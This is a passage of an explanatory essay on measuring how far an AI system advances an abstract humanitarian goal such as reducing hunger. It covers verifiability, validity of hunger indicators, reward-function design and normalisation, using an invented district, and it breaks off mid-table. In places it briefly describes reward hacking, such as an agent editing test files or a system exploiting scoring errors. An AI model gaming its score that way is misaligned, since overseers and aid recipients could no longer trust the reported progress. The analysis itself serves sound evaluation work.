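# Scoring how far an AI system has advanced a humanitarian goal

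## Abstract goals compared with well-defined computational tasks

Governments, charities and international agencies state many of their aims in phrases such as "reduce hunger" or "relieve suffering". They have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pursue these aims, for instance by forecasting food shortages or planning aid deliveries. Anyone who trains such a system, chooses between two of them or pays a supplier by results needs a numerical measure of how far the system has advanced the aim. Social statisticians and economists have worked for decades on measuring such progress. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, have worked on the related problem of how to reward a program for doing what its designers want when they can measure only something close to it.

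An *abstract objective* is a goal stated in words, with no agreed procedure for checking whether anyone has met it, while a *well-defined task* has a fixed procedure for deciding whether an answer is correct. A *score* is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how far the world has moved from its starting point towards an objective. *Partial achievement* is anything between those two ends, such as when hunger has fallen but some remains. Since nobody can observe "less hunger" directly, a score is based on *indicators*, which are observable evidence such as the share of children who are acutely malnourished. An indicator is one kind of *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the objective but may not match it.

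### Tasks that come with a check

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. Finding them takes some trial and error, but checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. This gap grows with the size of the number. If the number is hundreds of digits long, the search can take many computers months, while a laptop can do the multiplication in well under a thousandth of a second. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess. However, the task must be stated precisely, because without the words "both larger than 1", the useless answer "1 and 8,051" would pass.

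A formal proof works in much the same way. Its author writes it in an artificial language in which every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A program called a proof checker checks each line and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. This is why mathematicians could take AI results seriously so quickly. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points to new mathematical results from an OpenAI system that came with independently checkable proofs, and complains that the capacity to check AI systems themselves has not grown nearly as fast. The proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the theorem they cared about.

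Neither of these checks gives partial credit, so two numbers whose product is close to 8,051 score nothing. Many other well-defined tasks do allow partial success. Suppose a van must visit forty clinics. If the shortest possible route is 200 km and a planner finds one of 250 km, the planner scores 200/250, or 0.8. Often nobody knows the shortest route, but a lower bound can be used instead. If a calculation proves that no route can be shorter than 190 km, the 250 km route scores at least 190/250, or 0.76. Software can be scored by the share of tests it passes. That figure is exact, but it treats every test as equally important, so a payroll program that passes 49 of 50 tests scores 98% even if the one it fails checks whether people are paid the right amount.

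Graded checks now exist for some scientific work. *ResearchGym* (2026) is a benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, built from recent machine-learning papers. For each paper, it provides the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the researchers compared with their own, but withholds their new method. An AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) then has to devise its own method. The older methods' results set the baseline, and the researchers' result serves as a reference point. For example, if an older method hypothetically reached 60% accuracy and the researchers reached 80%, an agent that reached 70% would have covered half the distance.

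### Six differences

The table compares "reduce hunger" with the factoring problem on six points. At first, "reduce hunger" also seems scorable as progress from a floor towards a target.

| | Factoring a large number | "Reduce hunger" |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specification exist? | Yes, in one sentence | Only after somebody chooses whose hunger, of what kind, by when |
| Cost of checking | One multiplication | Field staff who travel, weigh and measure |
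| Delay before results show | None to speak of | Months or years |
| Agreement on what counts as progress | Complete | Partial, and dependent on values |
| Does the check cover the whole goal? | Yes | No, only the part that someone measures |
| Can the scored system affect the measurement? | No, if the checker runs separately | Yes, at many points |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) ranks agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle. An agent near the bottom pursues a single goal directly. Higher-ranked agents break a goal into subgoals and balance them against each other, sometimes under constraints of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen". Only agents at the top level can "interpret underspecified objectives". A bare instruction to reduce hunger is an objective of this kind. Splitting it into subgoals (stock the clinics,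 treat the sick children, keep the price of grain down) helps with planning but doesn't supply the missing specification, because an agent could complete every item and still leave people hungry if the list was wrong.

Expensive checks also tend to be slow. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population. Hunger programmes are similarly quick to propose and slow to test. The delay is a bigger problem for a machine-learning system than for a human planner, because a training run can use a very large number of checked answers, while a district survey yields one figure a year. Surveying a hundred districts for a decade would yield a thousand figures.

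Experts can disagree substantially when no fixed procedure settles a question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two separate committees of specialists in the field reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a rerun. Judgments about hunger have a further source of disagreement that more expertise won't remove. Two people with identical facts can differ over whether a programme that brings 300 mildly underfed children back to health achieves more than one that saves 30 who were close to death.

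Computational tasks have the smallest advantage in the fifth row, on whether the check covers the goal. A task can be well-defined and still have a check that is a bad proxy for the goal. If a programmer asks for code that sorts lists of names, and every test uses a list of three names, code that can only handle three names passes. Careful people make this kind of mistake too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, removed 15 tasks from its test suite and updated 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring functions had errors, or the tasks were easy to reward-hack, which means that a model could raise its score without doing the job. Human maintainers of software projects also rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, over code quality and breaches of project conventions.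 Calling a task "well-defined" therefore means that a checking procedure exists, not that passing it achieves the goal, although for factoring it does.

Coding tasks are also vulnerable on the sixth point, since an agent with permission to edit the test files can change the tests, but engineers can remove that permission. Doing the equivalent in a district is much harder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between agents in simulated environments, agents in physical environments, and agents in "mediated" environments, where the agent influences the world only through people. A system that plans aid for human staff to deliver is of the mediated kind, and the staff who carry out the plan may also be the staff who weigh the children. If the plan sends nurses to villages near the main road, both treatment and measurement will be concentrated there, and the recorded rate will improve more than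 the true one without anybody intending it. Engineers can also often reset a simulated environment and rerun it without the agent, which is impossible for a year in a district.

### Does ease of checking decide what AI can learn?

Wei turns the first few of these contrasts into a general claim, which he calls *verifier's law*: the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By verifiable he means five things:

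1. everyone agrees what a good solution is;
2. checking one takes seconds;
3. many checks can run at the same time;
4. the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
5. solutions to a single problem can be ranked from worse to better, which he calls continuous reward.

One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size, meets all five. A program can immediately test any proposed arrangement, and the smaller the outer hexagon, the better the solution.

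Wei gives two arguments for the law. The first is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. The second is that neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and quick, reliable, graded checks put a lot of information into each one. The second argument is better, because the first suffers from a selection effect. Wei comes close to stating this when he remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build benchmarks that are hard to check, we should expect the solved ones to be easy to check. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks favour tasks that suit precise specification, automatic grading, low budgets and short time horizons, and can therefore either overstate or understate what AI does in practice. The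 law holds up well as a rule of thumb, but "proportional" is a strong word for a relationship that nobody has plotted.

Of the five properties on Wei's list, hunger reduction strongly shows only the fifth, a finely graded result, since a malnutrition rate of 14% is better than 15%, and 15% is better than 16%. This makes it easy to forget that the other four properties are weak or absent. Wei notes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property and compensate by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems. The district has a finely graded result, but for only one problem, which it can attempt only once.

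Researchers disagree about whether the difficulty of checking is holding AI back, and for how long. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The agents couldn't judge when a problem was adequately solved, and they stopped with more than half of the budget unspent. They could also consult AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens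 of rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

METR's update of November 2026 provides similar evidence. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

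Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is still improving at hard-to-check tasks, even though it is worse at them. On a set of over a thousand conceptual arguments scored by human experts, AI models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd treats verifiability as a matter of degree and thinks AI is perhaps a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check tasks.

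Todd's argument about trends is the stronger one. Two papers graded at a single date, by people who knew that an AI had written them, can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. But Todd's examples are of limited use for judging progress on hunger, because in each of them somebody had already found a way to produce a score, if only by paying experts to read. Those tasks are expensive to check, whereas people have yet to agree on how to check an abstract objective. Todd may well be right that for less verifiable tasks the standard techniques "still work, they just take longer", but for child malnutrition that means waiting for harvests and surveys.

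Wei suggests that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance, as when a teacher prepares an answer key or a programmer writes a thorough set of tests. Building a score for a humanitarian goal is similar preparation. People first settle arguments over what to measure, how much each thing counts and who collects the data. The later calculation is then routine, and the quality of the result depends almost entirely on the preparation.

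### Why anyone wants a graded score

Scoring only whether a district reached its target discards nearly all the information useful for training, though an agency might prefer it for its simplicity. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. If the target were 5% malnutrition, a system that cut the rate from 20% to 6% would earn zero, the same as a system that did nothing, so training would not favor the actions that reduced malnutrition.

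Comparing planners raises the same problem. A ministry choosing between two AI planners, or between an AI planner and the office that previously did the job, will usually find that neither reached the target. It needs to know which came closer and whether the difference justifies the price.

Accountability is the remaining reason, and may matter most to the people the programme is meant to help. As Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, the researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that AI has made work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge. Good logs of a system's conduct, especially its failures, therefore become more valuable, as does a party willing to answer for the results. A published score gives a donor or a parliament a standard to hold a supplier to. It also gives the supplier a motive to make the number look good, so a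 score suited to comparing research prototypes may be unsuitable for deciding who gets paid.

### A district with 10,000 young children

An invented district, used as an example here and in later sections, has 10,000 children under five, of whom 20% are acutely malnourished (roughly, dangerously thin for their height). The health authority wants to reduce the rate to 5%. It uses an AI system to plan which clinics receive therapeutic food, where mobile teams go, and which families get cash. A year later, the rate is 14%, according to a survey.

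The simplest score divides the distance covered by the distance the authority wanted to cover:

score = (starting rate − current rate) / (starting rate − target rate) = (20 − 14) / (20 − 5) = 6/15 = 40%

The number of malnourished children under five has fallen by 600, from 2,000 to 1,400, but the authority wanted a fall of 1,500. The calculation is the same as for the invented *ResearchGym* figures, with the starting rate as the baseline and the target in place of the researchers' result. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the district hits the target. It is negative if malnutrition rises, so a rate of 23% would give −0.2.

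The score is sensitive to the choice of target and to errors in the first survey. If the authority had set a target of 10%, the same fall of 600 children would have given a score of 60%. If the first survey was slightly off and the true starting rate was 18%, the score would be 4/13, or about 31%. A fall of 600 also does not mean that 600 particular children recovered, because in a year roughly a fifth of the under-fives turn five and drop out of the count, and newborns take their place.

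Besides these faults in the formula's inputs, the score can go wrong in other ways. Thinness may not be a valid indicator of hunger, since diarrhoea also makes children thin. The formula gives the same credit for every percentage point, although the last few points before the target may be the hardest to gain. It also has no place for a second indicator, such as child deaths. If one were added, somebody would have to decide how much each indicator counts, and the ministry, the donors and the families may well disagree. The survey teams may have missed villages cut off by a flood, or a clinic may have recorded weights that nobody measured.

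The score also has to separate the AI system's effect from other causes. If the rains were good that year, malnutrition would have fallen somewhat anyway, and the system deserves credit only for the rest. A funder who doesn't want to wait a year for a survey might have another AI model mark the system's written plans against a list of criteria, but then the marker's mistakes become part of the score. All of these errors could arise even if the system does not optimise for its score. A system that has learned to raise the score will tend to exploit the errors that favour it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The defences against this all have drawbacks and gaps, and how many errors remain determines whether the authority can safely use its 40% to train the next system, to choose a supplier, or to pay one.

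## Turning a humanitarian goal into measurable indicators

The 40% score in the district example is based on the number of dangerously thin children. If the health authority's real aim is to reduce hunger, that is only one way to measure it. Interviewers could ask parents whether they had skipped meals, or officials could add up the food on sale in the markets, and either method might give a different score for the year. Social scientists face the same problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology, and they have a fairly standard way of setting out the choices.

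### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply one version of it to the evaluation of AI systems. They adapted it from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, and it has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word such as "hunger".
2. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, which links the word to things that somebody could observe.
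3. The *measuring instrument* is the procedure that produces numbers, such as a questionnaire together with the rule for combining the answers.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

Choosing a definition means deciding what a concept should include, which doesn't require the technical skill needed to build an instrument. A mother in the district can say whether "hunger" should include worry about next month's food without knowing any statistics, though survey specialists are better placed to say whether a translated question still works. Wallach and colleagues want to debate definitions separately from instruments so that people like her can take part, and they complain that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from a vague concept to an instrument. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review that supports the complaint. The review covered 445 benchmarks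 for language models (the systems behind chatbots), and more than half either used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition.

Specialists in hunger do have explicit definitions, but they have several, and each comes with its own instrument.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) developed the Food Insecurity Experience Scale (FIES) to measure how hard people find it to get adequate food. Interviewers ask eight yes-or-no questions, which FAO's *Indicator* lists in full. The first is whether the person worried about not having enough to eat in the past year, and the last is whether they went a whole day without eating. Every question specifies a lack of money or other resources as the reason, so a religious fast doesn't count. To turn the answers into a number, FAO uses the Rasch model, a formula that places people and questions on a single scale of severity.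 For a person at position *a* and a question at position *b*,

probability of answering yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A person at the same point on the scale as a question has a 50% chance of answering yes to it, and a person two units higher has an 88% chance. Questions that few people answer yes to are high on the scale. FAO then estimates each respondent's probability of being moderately or severely food insecure and averages these probabilities over the population. For 2025 the result was 25.8% of the world's people, or 2.1 billion, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Zero hunger*.

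The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is designed to find food crises. It is based on whether households can meet their basic needs without harmful ways of coping, such as selling the assets they live off. A committee of analysts looks at data on diets, livelihoods, malnutrition and deaths, and agrees on a phase for each area, from 1 (minimal) to 5 (famine). An area is in a given phase if at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one, according to FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* For famine, at least 20% of people must have an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition must reach 30%, and deaths must reach 2 per 10,000 people per day. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *Food crises* (2026) that 266 million people in 47 countries and territories were in phase 3 ("crisis") or worse in 2025.

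The thinness recorded in the district survey is called wasting, and it is defined by children's body measurements, without reference to food. Measuring it requires scales, a height board and the World Health Organization's growth standards. *Association between wasting and food insecurity among children under five years* defines a child as wasted if their weight is more than two standard deviations below the median for their height, and as severely wasted if it is more than three below. Worldwide, 6.6% of children under five were wasted in 2024.

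The fourth level also depends on where people used the instrument. The IPC figure was 296 million people across 53 countries in 2024 and fell by 30 million in 2025, but the share of assessed people who were in crisis rose from 22.3% to 22.9%. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* notes that Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, which lacked comparable data in 2025, had more than 27 million acutely food-insecure people the year before. Their absence from the 2025 figure could account for nearly all of the fall.

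The instruments even show opposite trends over the last decade. The UN also publishes the prevalence of undernourishment, which FAO estimates from each country's total calorie supply and a model of how people share it. This fell slightly, from 8.0% of the world's population in 2015 to 7.8% in 2025. Over the same years, the number of people who were food insecure on the FIES rose by 527 million, much more than population growth can explain. Wasting fell from 7.4% in 2012 to 6.6% in 2024. The share of young children who eat a minimally varied diet hardly changed in a decade, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). If an AI system had been put in charge of reducing world hunger in 2015, its score today would be slightly positive, clearly negative or about zero, depending on which of these indicators was used.

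AI is likely to make such choices more common. Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in *The Measurement Revolution?* that researchers used to take whatever measure of a concept they could get, whereas a language model can now draft many plausible definitions and apply each one cheaply to huge amounts of text. They add that the model cannot determine which definition answers the researcher's question.

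### Five ways for a hunger score to be invalid

*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Nobody has a list of truly hungry people to check a hunger score against, so the evidence for its validity has to be indirect. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence, five of which matter most here.

*Content validity* concerns whether the definition and the instrument cover the important parts of the concept. FAO recognises four main dimensions of food security: availability, access, utilisation (roughly, whether the body can make use of the food) and stability. The FIES covers only access, and FAO acknowledges that no single tool covers all four. If the district based its score on the FIES alone, an AI system that sent cash to poor families would score well, while one that cleaned up the wells might score nothing, even if fewer children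 fell ill. The score would also leave out children's own food insecurity, because the FIES can measure only whether they live with food-insecure adults.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it gives similar results to other, already validated measures of the same or similar concepts. In the Food Security Portal's *Measuring the state of global food insecurity*, Derek Headey of the International Food Policy Research Institute gives examples where the Food Insecurity Experience Scale (FIES) fails this test. In Niger in 2021, 50.6% of people lived in extreme poverty, but only 7.7% were severely food insecure according to the FIES. In Jamaica, Peru and the Dominican Republic, poverty is under 5%, but FIES food insecurity is above 20%. Within Nigeria, FIES food insecurity is higher in the south than in the north, even though the north has far more poverty and child malnutrition.

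On the other side, *Investigating the role of climate-related disasters* cites correlations of 0.79 between the FIES and undernourishment and 0.60 between the FIES and child malnutrition. But undernourishment estimates are national, so the first correlation can only compare whole countries, and it can still be strong if the two measures differ widely in a few of them. It is also weak support for scoring a district, where the authority needs to compare villages or years. The Nigerian result, which is closer to that use, is discouraging.

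Even two measures of thinness can disagree. Instead of weighing a child, health workers often put a tape around the upper arm and count the child as malnourished if it measures under 125 mm. *Concordance between estimates of acute malnutrition* reports that, in surveys from humanitarian settings, the two methods agreed on only about 35% of the children aged 6 to 23 months whom either method counted as malnourished, and on 14% of those aged two to four. Roberfroid, Huybregts and colleagues (2015), in *Inconsistent diagnosis of acute malnutrition by weight-for-height and mid-upper arm circumference*, examined 16 surveys from four countries to see whether age, sex, stunted growth or long legs could explain the mismatch. Age explains part of it, because children's arms grow but the 125 mm cutoff is the same at every age. Adjusting the arm measurement for age in the humanitarian surveys doubled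 the overlap among the older children to 28%.

A measure lacks *discriminant validity* if it tracks something it should be distinct from. Wasting has this problem as a measure of hunger, probably mainly because it also tracks disease. FEWS NET notes that acute malnutrition can be high in areas with no acute food insecurity. *Household Food Insecurity and Its Association with Nutritional Status of Children*, a study of a district in southern Ethiopia, found wasting almost as common in food-secure households as in food-insecure ones. *The role of household food insecurity in malnutrition among Indonesian children*, a review of Indonesian research, found a significant link to wasting in only one of the studies it compared, and suggests that recent illness may matter more. Some of those studies were probably too small to detect a modest link, and long periods without enough food certainly cause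 wasting in children. Still, an outbreak of diarrhoea could lower a district's "hunger" score in a year when every family had plenty to eat.

Whether this is a failure depends on the definition. If the authority means "children without enough food", illness distorts the measure. If it means "malnourished children", illness is one of the things it wants to reduce, so the score should reflect it. AI evaluation has a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that "capabilities" extracted statistically from many benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

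*Predictive validity* is how well a measure forecasts something outside the concept that is known to go with it. A good measure of food insecurity should help to predict where children are stunted or wasted, but Headey found that monetary poverty predicts both across countries better than either the FIES or undernourishment does. An authority looking for thin children might therefore do better with an income survey than with a hunger questionnaire. Dell and Rambachan caution that if the theory connecting two things is weak, a failed prediction may discredit the theory rather than the measure. That could well be the case here, because wasting has so many causes. FAO's own *Measuring hunger, food security and food consumption* describes the FIES as the wrong tool for monitoring malnutrition, so poor results from using it that way aren't really a flaw in the scale.

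The remaining kind, *consequential validity*, concerns the effects of using a measurement. The IPC's 20% line between phase 2 and phase 3 is meant to trigger aid, and donors often suspect the committees of inflating their figures to get it. Erin Lentz and colleagues tested this in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), using nearly 10,000 area assessments from 2017 to 2023. Inflated figures would put an unusual number of areas at or just above 20%, but the researchers found too many just below the line and too few just above it. They also used the survey data that committees rely on to estimate that 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks that committees worry about being accused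 of exaggeration and undercount when in doubt.

The bunching below the line is the more convincing of the two results. The estimate of 66 million missing people depends on averaging several food-security indicators, which the researchers point out are often only weakly correlated, and nobody can observe the true number. Either way, the threshold seems to have changed what people write down. The same could happen in the district if a donor sent emergency food only when malnutrition passed 15%. Families may also distort their answers if they think aid depends on them, which is why FAO advises against using interviewers whom people associate with an aid programme.

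### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Once an authority has settled on a definition, it must choose which stage to measure in the chain from spending to relief. *Inputs* are what a programme uses, such as money and staff. *Outputs* are what it delivers, such as meals or sachets of therapeutic food. *Outcomes* are the changes in people's lives, such as children who recover.

Inputs are easy to count but are poor measures of hunger. The UN's progress page on ending hunger reports that governments spent a record $725 billion on agriculture in 2024, although agriculture's share of government spending fell from 2.09% in 2015 to 1.83%. Neither figure shows whether people ate better.

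FEWS NET's maps show outputs and outcomes separately. An area's colour shows its phase, which describes how people are faring. A food bag symbol shows that at least a quarter of households are getting at least a quarter of their calories from humanitarian aid. An area can receive that much aid and still be in phase 4, which is an emergency, so a score based only on deliveries would make the operation look successful.

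Agencies still have decent reasons to count outputs. They can count meals the same day instead of waiting for the annual survey. A supplier controls its deliveries but not a measles outbreak, so it will reasonably prefer a contract that pays by the meal. However, such a contract assumes that everything between the meal's delivery and the child's recovery goes as planned.

### Asking why until it stops being useful

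*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers a more systematic way to choose what to measure. A reward function is the formula that produces the numerical reward in reinforcement learning. The procedure has three steps, and the last sets the weights.

The designer starts by listing every objective that comes to mind and asking why each one matters. In a driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both about saving time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" are about saving money. The designer keeps asking why until the answers are *fundamental objectives*, which matter for their own sake and together cover the original list.

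The district's first list of goals might be to keep the clinics stocked, send mobile teams to remote villages and pay cash to poor families. Asking why each item matters reduces the list to one goal, "fewer malnourished children". The district stocks clinics so that thin children get therapeutic food and recover, and the mobile teams and cash serve the same purpose. Asking why also shows that a full storeroom is only a means to that goal. An AI system rewarded for full storerooms might never hand anything out.

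But the authority could keep asking why. Malnutrition matters because it kills children and does lasting harm to survivors, and that matters because children should live good lives. That last objective is even harder to measure than "reduce hunger". Shi and Knox stop when the fundamental objectives "satisfactorily cover" the original ones, which leaves the designer to judge when that is. A health ministry would probably stop at deaths, and a children's charity might go on to schooling and play. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, they would be choosing different systematised concepts, and asking why again does not settle which is right.

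The designer next finds measurable *outcome variables* for each fundamental objective. A set of variables *captures* an objective if some calculation on them approximates it well enough. For "minimize time", the variable is the length of the trip in seconds. For "minimize collisions", Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes). Such a choice can easily introduce a validity problem, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian produces a high reading without a collision. If no measurable variable exists, they advise breaking the objective into more concrete parts, and if a variable isn't observable during training, using its causes instead. A district that weighs its children only once a year would be tempted to use causes in this way.

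### The cheapest set of variables

Measuring every variable is expensive and often redundant, so the second step is to select which ones to measure. Shi and Knox draw the candidate variables as a *causal graph*, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and mark the variables that the reward must account for. A set of variables *covers* a variable if the set includes it, or if the variable has causes on the graph and the set covers all of them. The task is to find the cheapest set to measure that covers every marked variable.

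The table gives an invented graph for the district, in which only malnutrition is marked.

| Variable | How the authority measures it | Cost per year | Direct causes on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food delivered | Receipts that nurses sign | $2,000 | None |
| Cash paid | Payment records | $1,000 | None |
| Illness | Monthly visits to ask about fever and diarrhoea | $6,000 | None |
| Diet | Household survey of what children ate | $5,000 | Food delivered, cash paid |
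| Malnutrition | Teams that weigh and measure children | $12,000 | Diet, illness |

The arrows must not form a loop, but in reality illness makes children thin and thin children fall ill more easily. Shi and Knox remove such loops by fixing an order in time, so "illness" here means illness during the year, and "malnutrition" means the malnutrition rate at the end of the year.

Three sets of indicators cover malnutrition without including anything unnecessary. The authority can measure malnutrition itself for $12,000. It can measure diet and illness, the two direct causes, for $11,000. Or it can measure illness along with the causes of diet, which are food delivered and cash paid, for $9,000.

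The options are easy to compare by hand with five variables, but their number doubles with each added variable. Shi and Knox prove that a choice covers the marked variables exactly when it blocks every path to them from the variables with no causes. Finding the cheapest cover is therefore a *minimum cut* problem, a standard problem with fast algorithms. Each variable is like a pipe whose capacity is its measuring cost, with water entering at food, cash and illness and draining out at malnutrition. The cheapest cover is the cheapest set of pipes to close so that no water gets through. Its cost equals the largest flow the network can carry, by a theorem from the 1950s. Here 2 units can flow in through food, 1 through cash and 6 through illness, 9 in total, and the diet and malnutrition pipes are wide enough to carry them, so no cover costs less than $9,000.

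The mathematics is correct, but the cheapest plan does not include weighing children. The method has replaced the outcome with a survey of illness and two counts of what the programme hands out.

Suppose trucks deliver 100 tonnes of food, nurses sign for all of it, and thieves take 60 tonnes that night. The receipts still show 100 tonnes. The children's diets get worse, and more of them become malnourished, but none of the three measured variables has to change. The reward would be the same as if the children had eaten all the food.

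One response is that the graph was wrong to leave out theft, which is also a cause of diet. If investigating theft costs $10,000 a year, covering malnutrition through food, cash, theft and illness now costs $19,000, and the cheapest choice becomes diet and illness, at $11,000. This is an improvement because a survey of what children ate will pick up the effect of stolen food even if no one suspects a theft.

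But theft is only the cause that somebody thought of. Parents also sell rations to pay for medicine, or share them among six children when the plan assumed two. An accurate graph would have an extra cause of malnutrition called "everything else". Nobody can measure that variable, so its measurement cost is infinite. The path from "everything else" to malnutrition contains only those two variables, so any affordable cover has to include malnutrition itself. The authority would again have to weigh children for $12,000. By Shi and Knox's theorem, the second step can therefore save money on measuring an outcome only if the graph contains all of that outcome's causes.

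Shi and Knox do state that they assume people can determine the causal relationships. They justify the substitution by arguing that a downstream variable reflects the effects of the variables upstream of it. But that seems a better reason to measure only the effect than to measure only the causes. Measuring only the causes works if they determine the effect completely and somebody knows the formula. Both may be true in a simulated driving task, where the designer wrote the rules that connect causes to effects, but neither is guaranteed in a district. The paper gives proofs but does not test the method on a real task. The substitution also seems hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that designers should avoid rewarding intermediate behaviour because doing so builds in their own ideas about how to do the job. Rewarding tonnes of food delivered does this, and it would push an AI system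 towards delivering food even if clean water would help the children more.

The authority should still collect the receipts. They arrive every week and cost little, and a gap between the food delivered and the food eaten is the first sign of theft. But the authority also has to weigh the children, and once it has several indicators, it needs a rule for combining them.

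## Giving partial credit and combining indicators into one score

Suppose the district's health authority settles on three indicators: the share of young children who eat a varied diet, the share of households with clean water, and the malnutrition rate. It can't simply average the percentages, because a high figure is good for diet and water but bad for malnutrition, and ten points on one may matter much more than ten points on another. Statisticians usually put all the indicators on a common scale from 0 to 1 before combining them, which they call *normalisation*.

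### Floors, targets and curves

Normalisation requires a *floor*, which is the value that scores 0, and a *target*, which is the value that scores 1. On a straight scale,

score = (value − floor) / (target − floor)

This also works when lower values are better. The district's malnutrition score of 0.4 came from such a scale, with the starting rate of 20% as the floor and 5% as the target.

The choice of floor can change the result as much as the choice of target. If the authority used a floor of 30%, the malnutrition rate in the IPC's definition of famine, a rate of 14% would score 0.64. But the district would have begun the year at 0.40, so its gain would be 0.24. The score measures progress when the floor is the starting rate, and current conditions when the floor is fixed. A neighbouring district that began at 8% and stayed there would score 0 on progress and 0.88 on the fixed scale, so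 a funder needs to know which kind of score it has.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990 to compare countries on health, education and income. The index uses fixed floors. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) put the floor for life expectancy at 20 years, because no country fell below that in the twentieth century, and the target at 85. For income per person, the floor is $100 a year and the target is $75,000. Nine countries were above the income target in 2023, and their income beyond it adds nothing to their scores.

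UNDP scores income on a logarithmic scale because it expects each additional dollar to benefit people less than the one before. Any doubling of income therefore adds about 0.105 to the score, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $10,000 to $20,000. On a linear scale, the first doubling would add 0.013 and the second 0.134.

A similar logarithmic curve for malnutrition would give more credit per point near the target, where progress may be hardest. Cutting the rate from 20% to 10% would earn half the credit and cutting it from 10% to 5% the other half, so the district's 14% would score 0.26 instead of 0.40. But the first cut means 1,000 fewer malnourished children and the second only 500. Unlike UNDP's curve, which reflects how much good the money does, this one would reflect how hard the work is. That may be fair when comparing two teams of staff, but as a reward for an AI system that plans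 aid for several districts, it would favour the places with the fewest malnourished children.

### Children just below the line

The malnutrition rate depends on a threshold, because each child either counts as malnourished or doesn't. Suppose the threshold for children of a certain height is 10 kg. One child of that height weighs 9.8 kg and another weighs 9.0 kg, and the system can arrange enough food for one of them to gain 200 g. The malnutrition rate falls only if the heavier child gets the food. A system rewarded for lowering the rate would therefore do best by looking for children just below the threshold.

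Economists have the same problem with poverty lines. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures in 1984 that Alkire and Foster (2007), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, build on. It takes each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the line, raises it to a power α, and averages the results over the whole population, with everyone above the line counting as 0. If α is 0, this is just the share of people who are poor. If α is 1, it is the average shortfall, and if α is 2, larger shortfalls count disproportionately. For the two children, before dividing by the population, the improvements are:

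| | The 9.8 kg child gains 200 g | The 9.0 kg child gains 200 g |
|---|---|---|
| Number below the line (α = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Shortfall (α = 1) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Squared shortfall (α = 2) | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |

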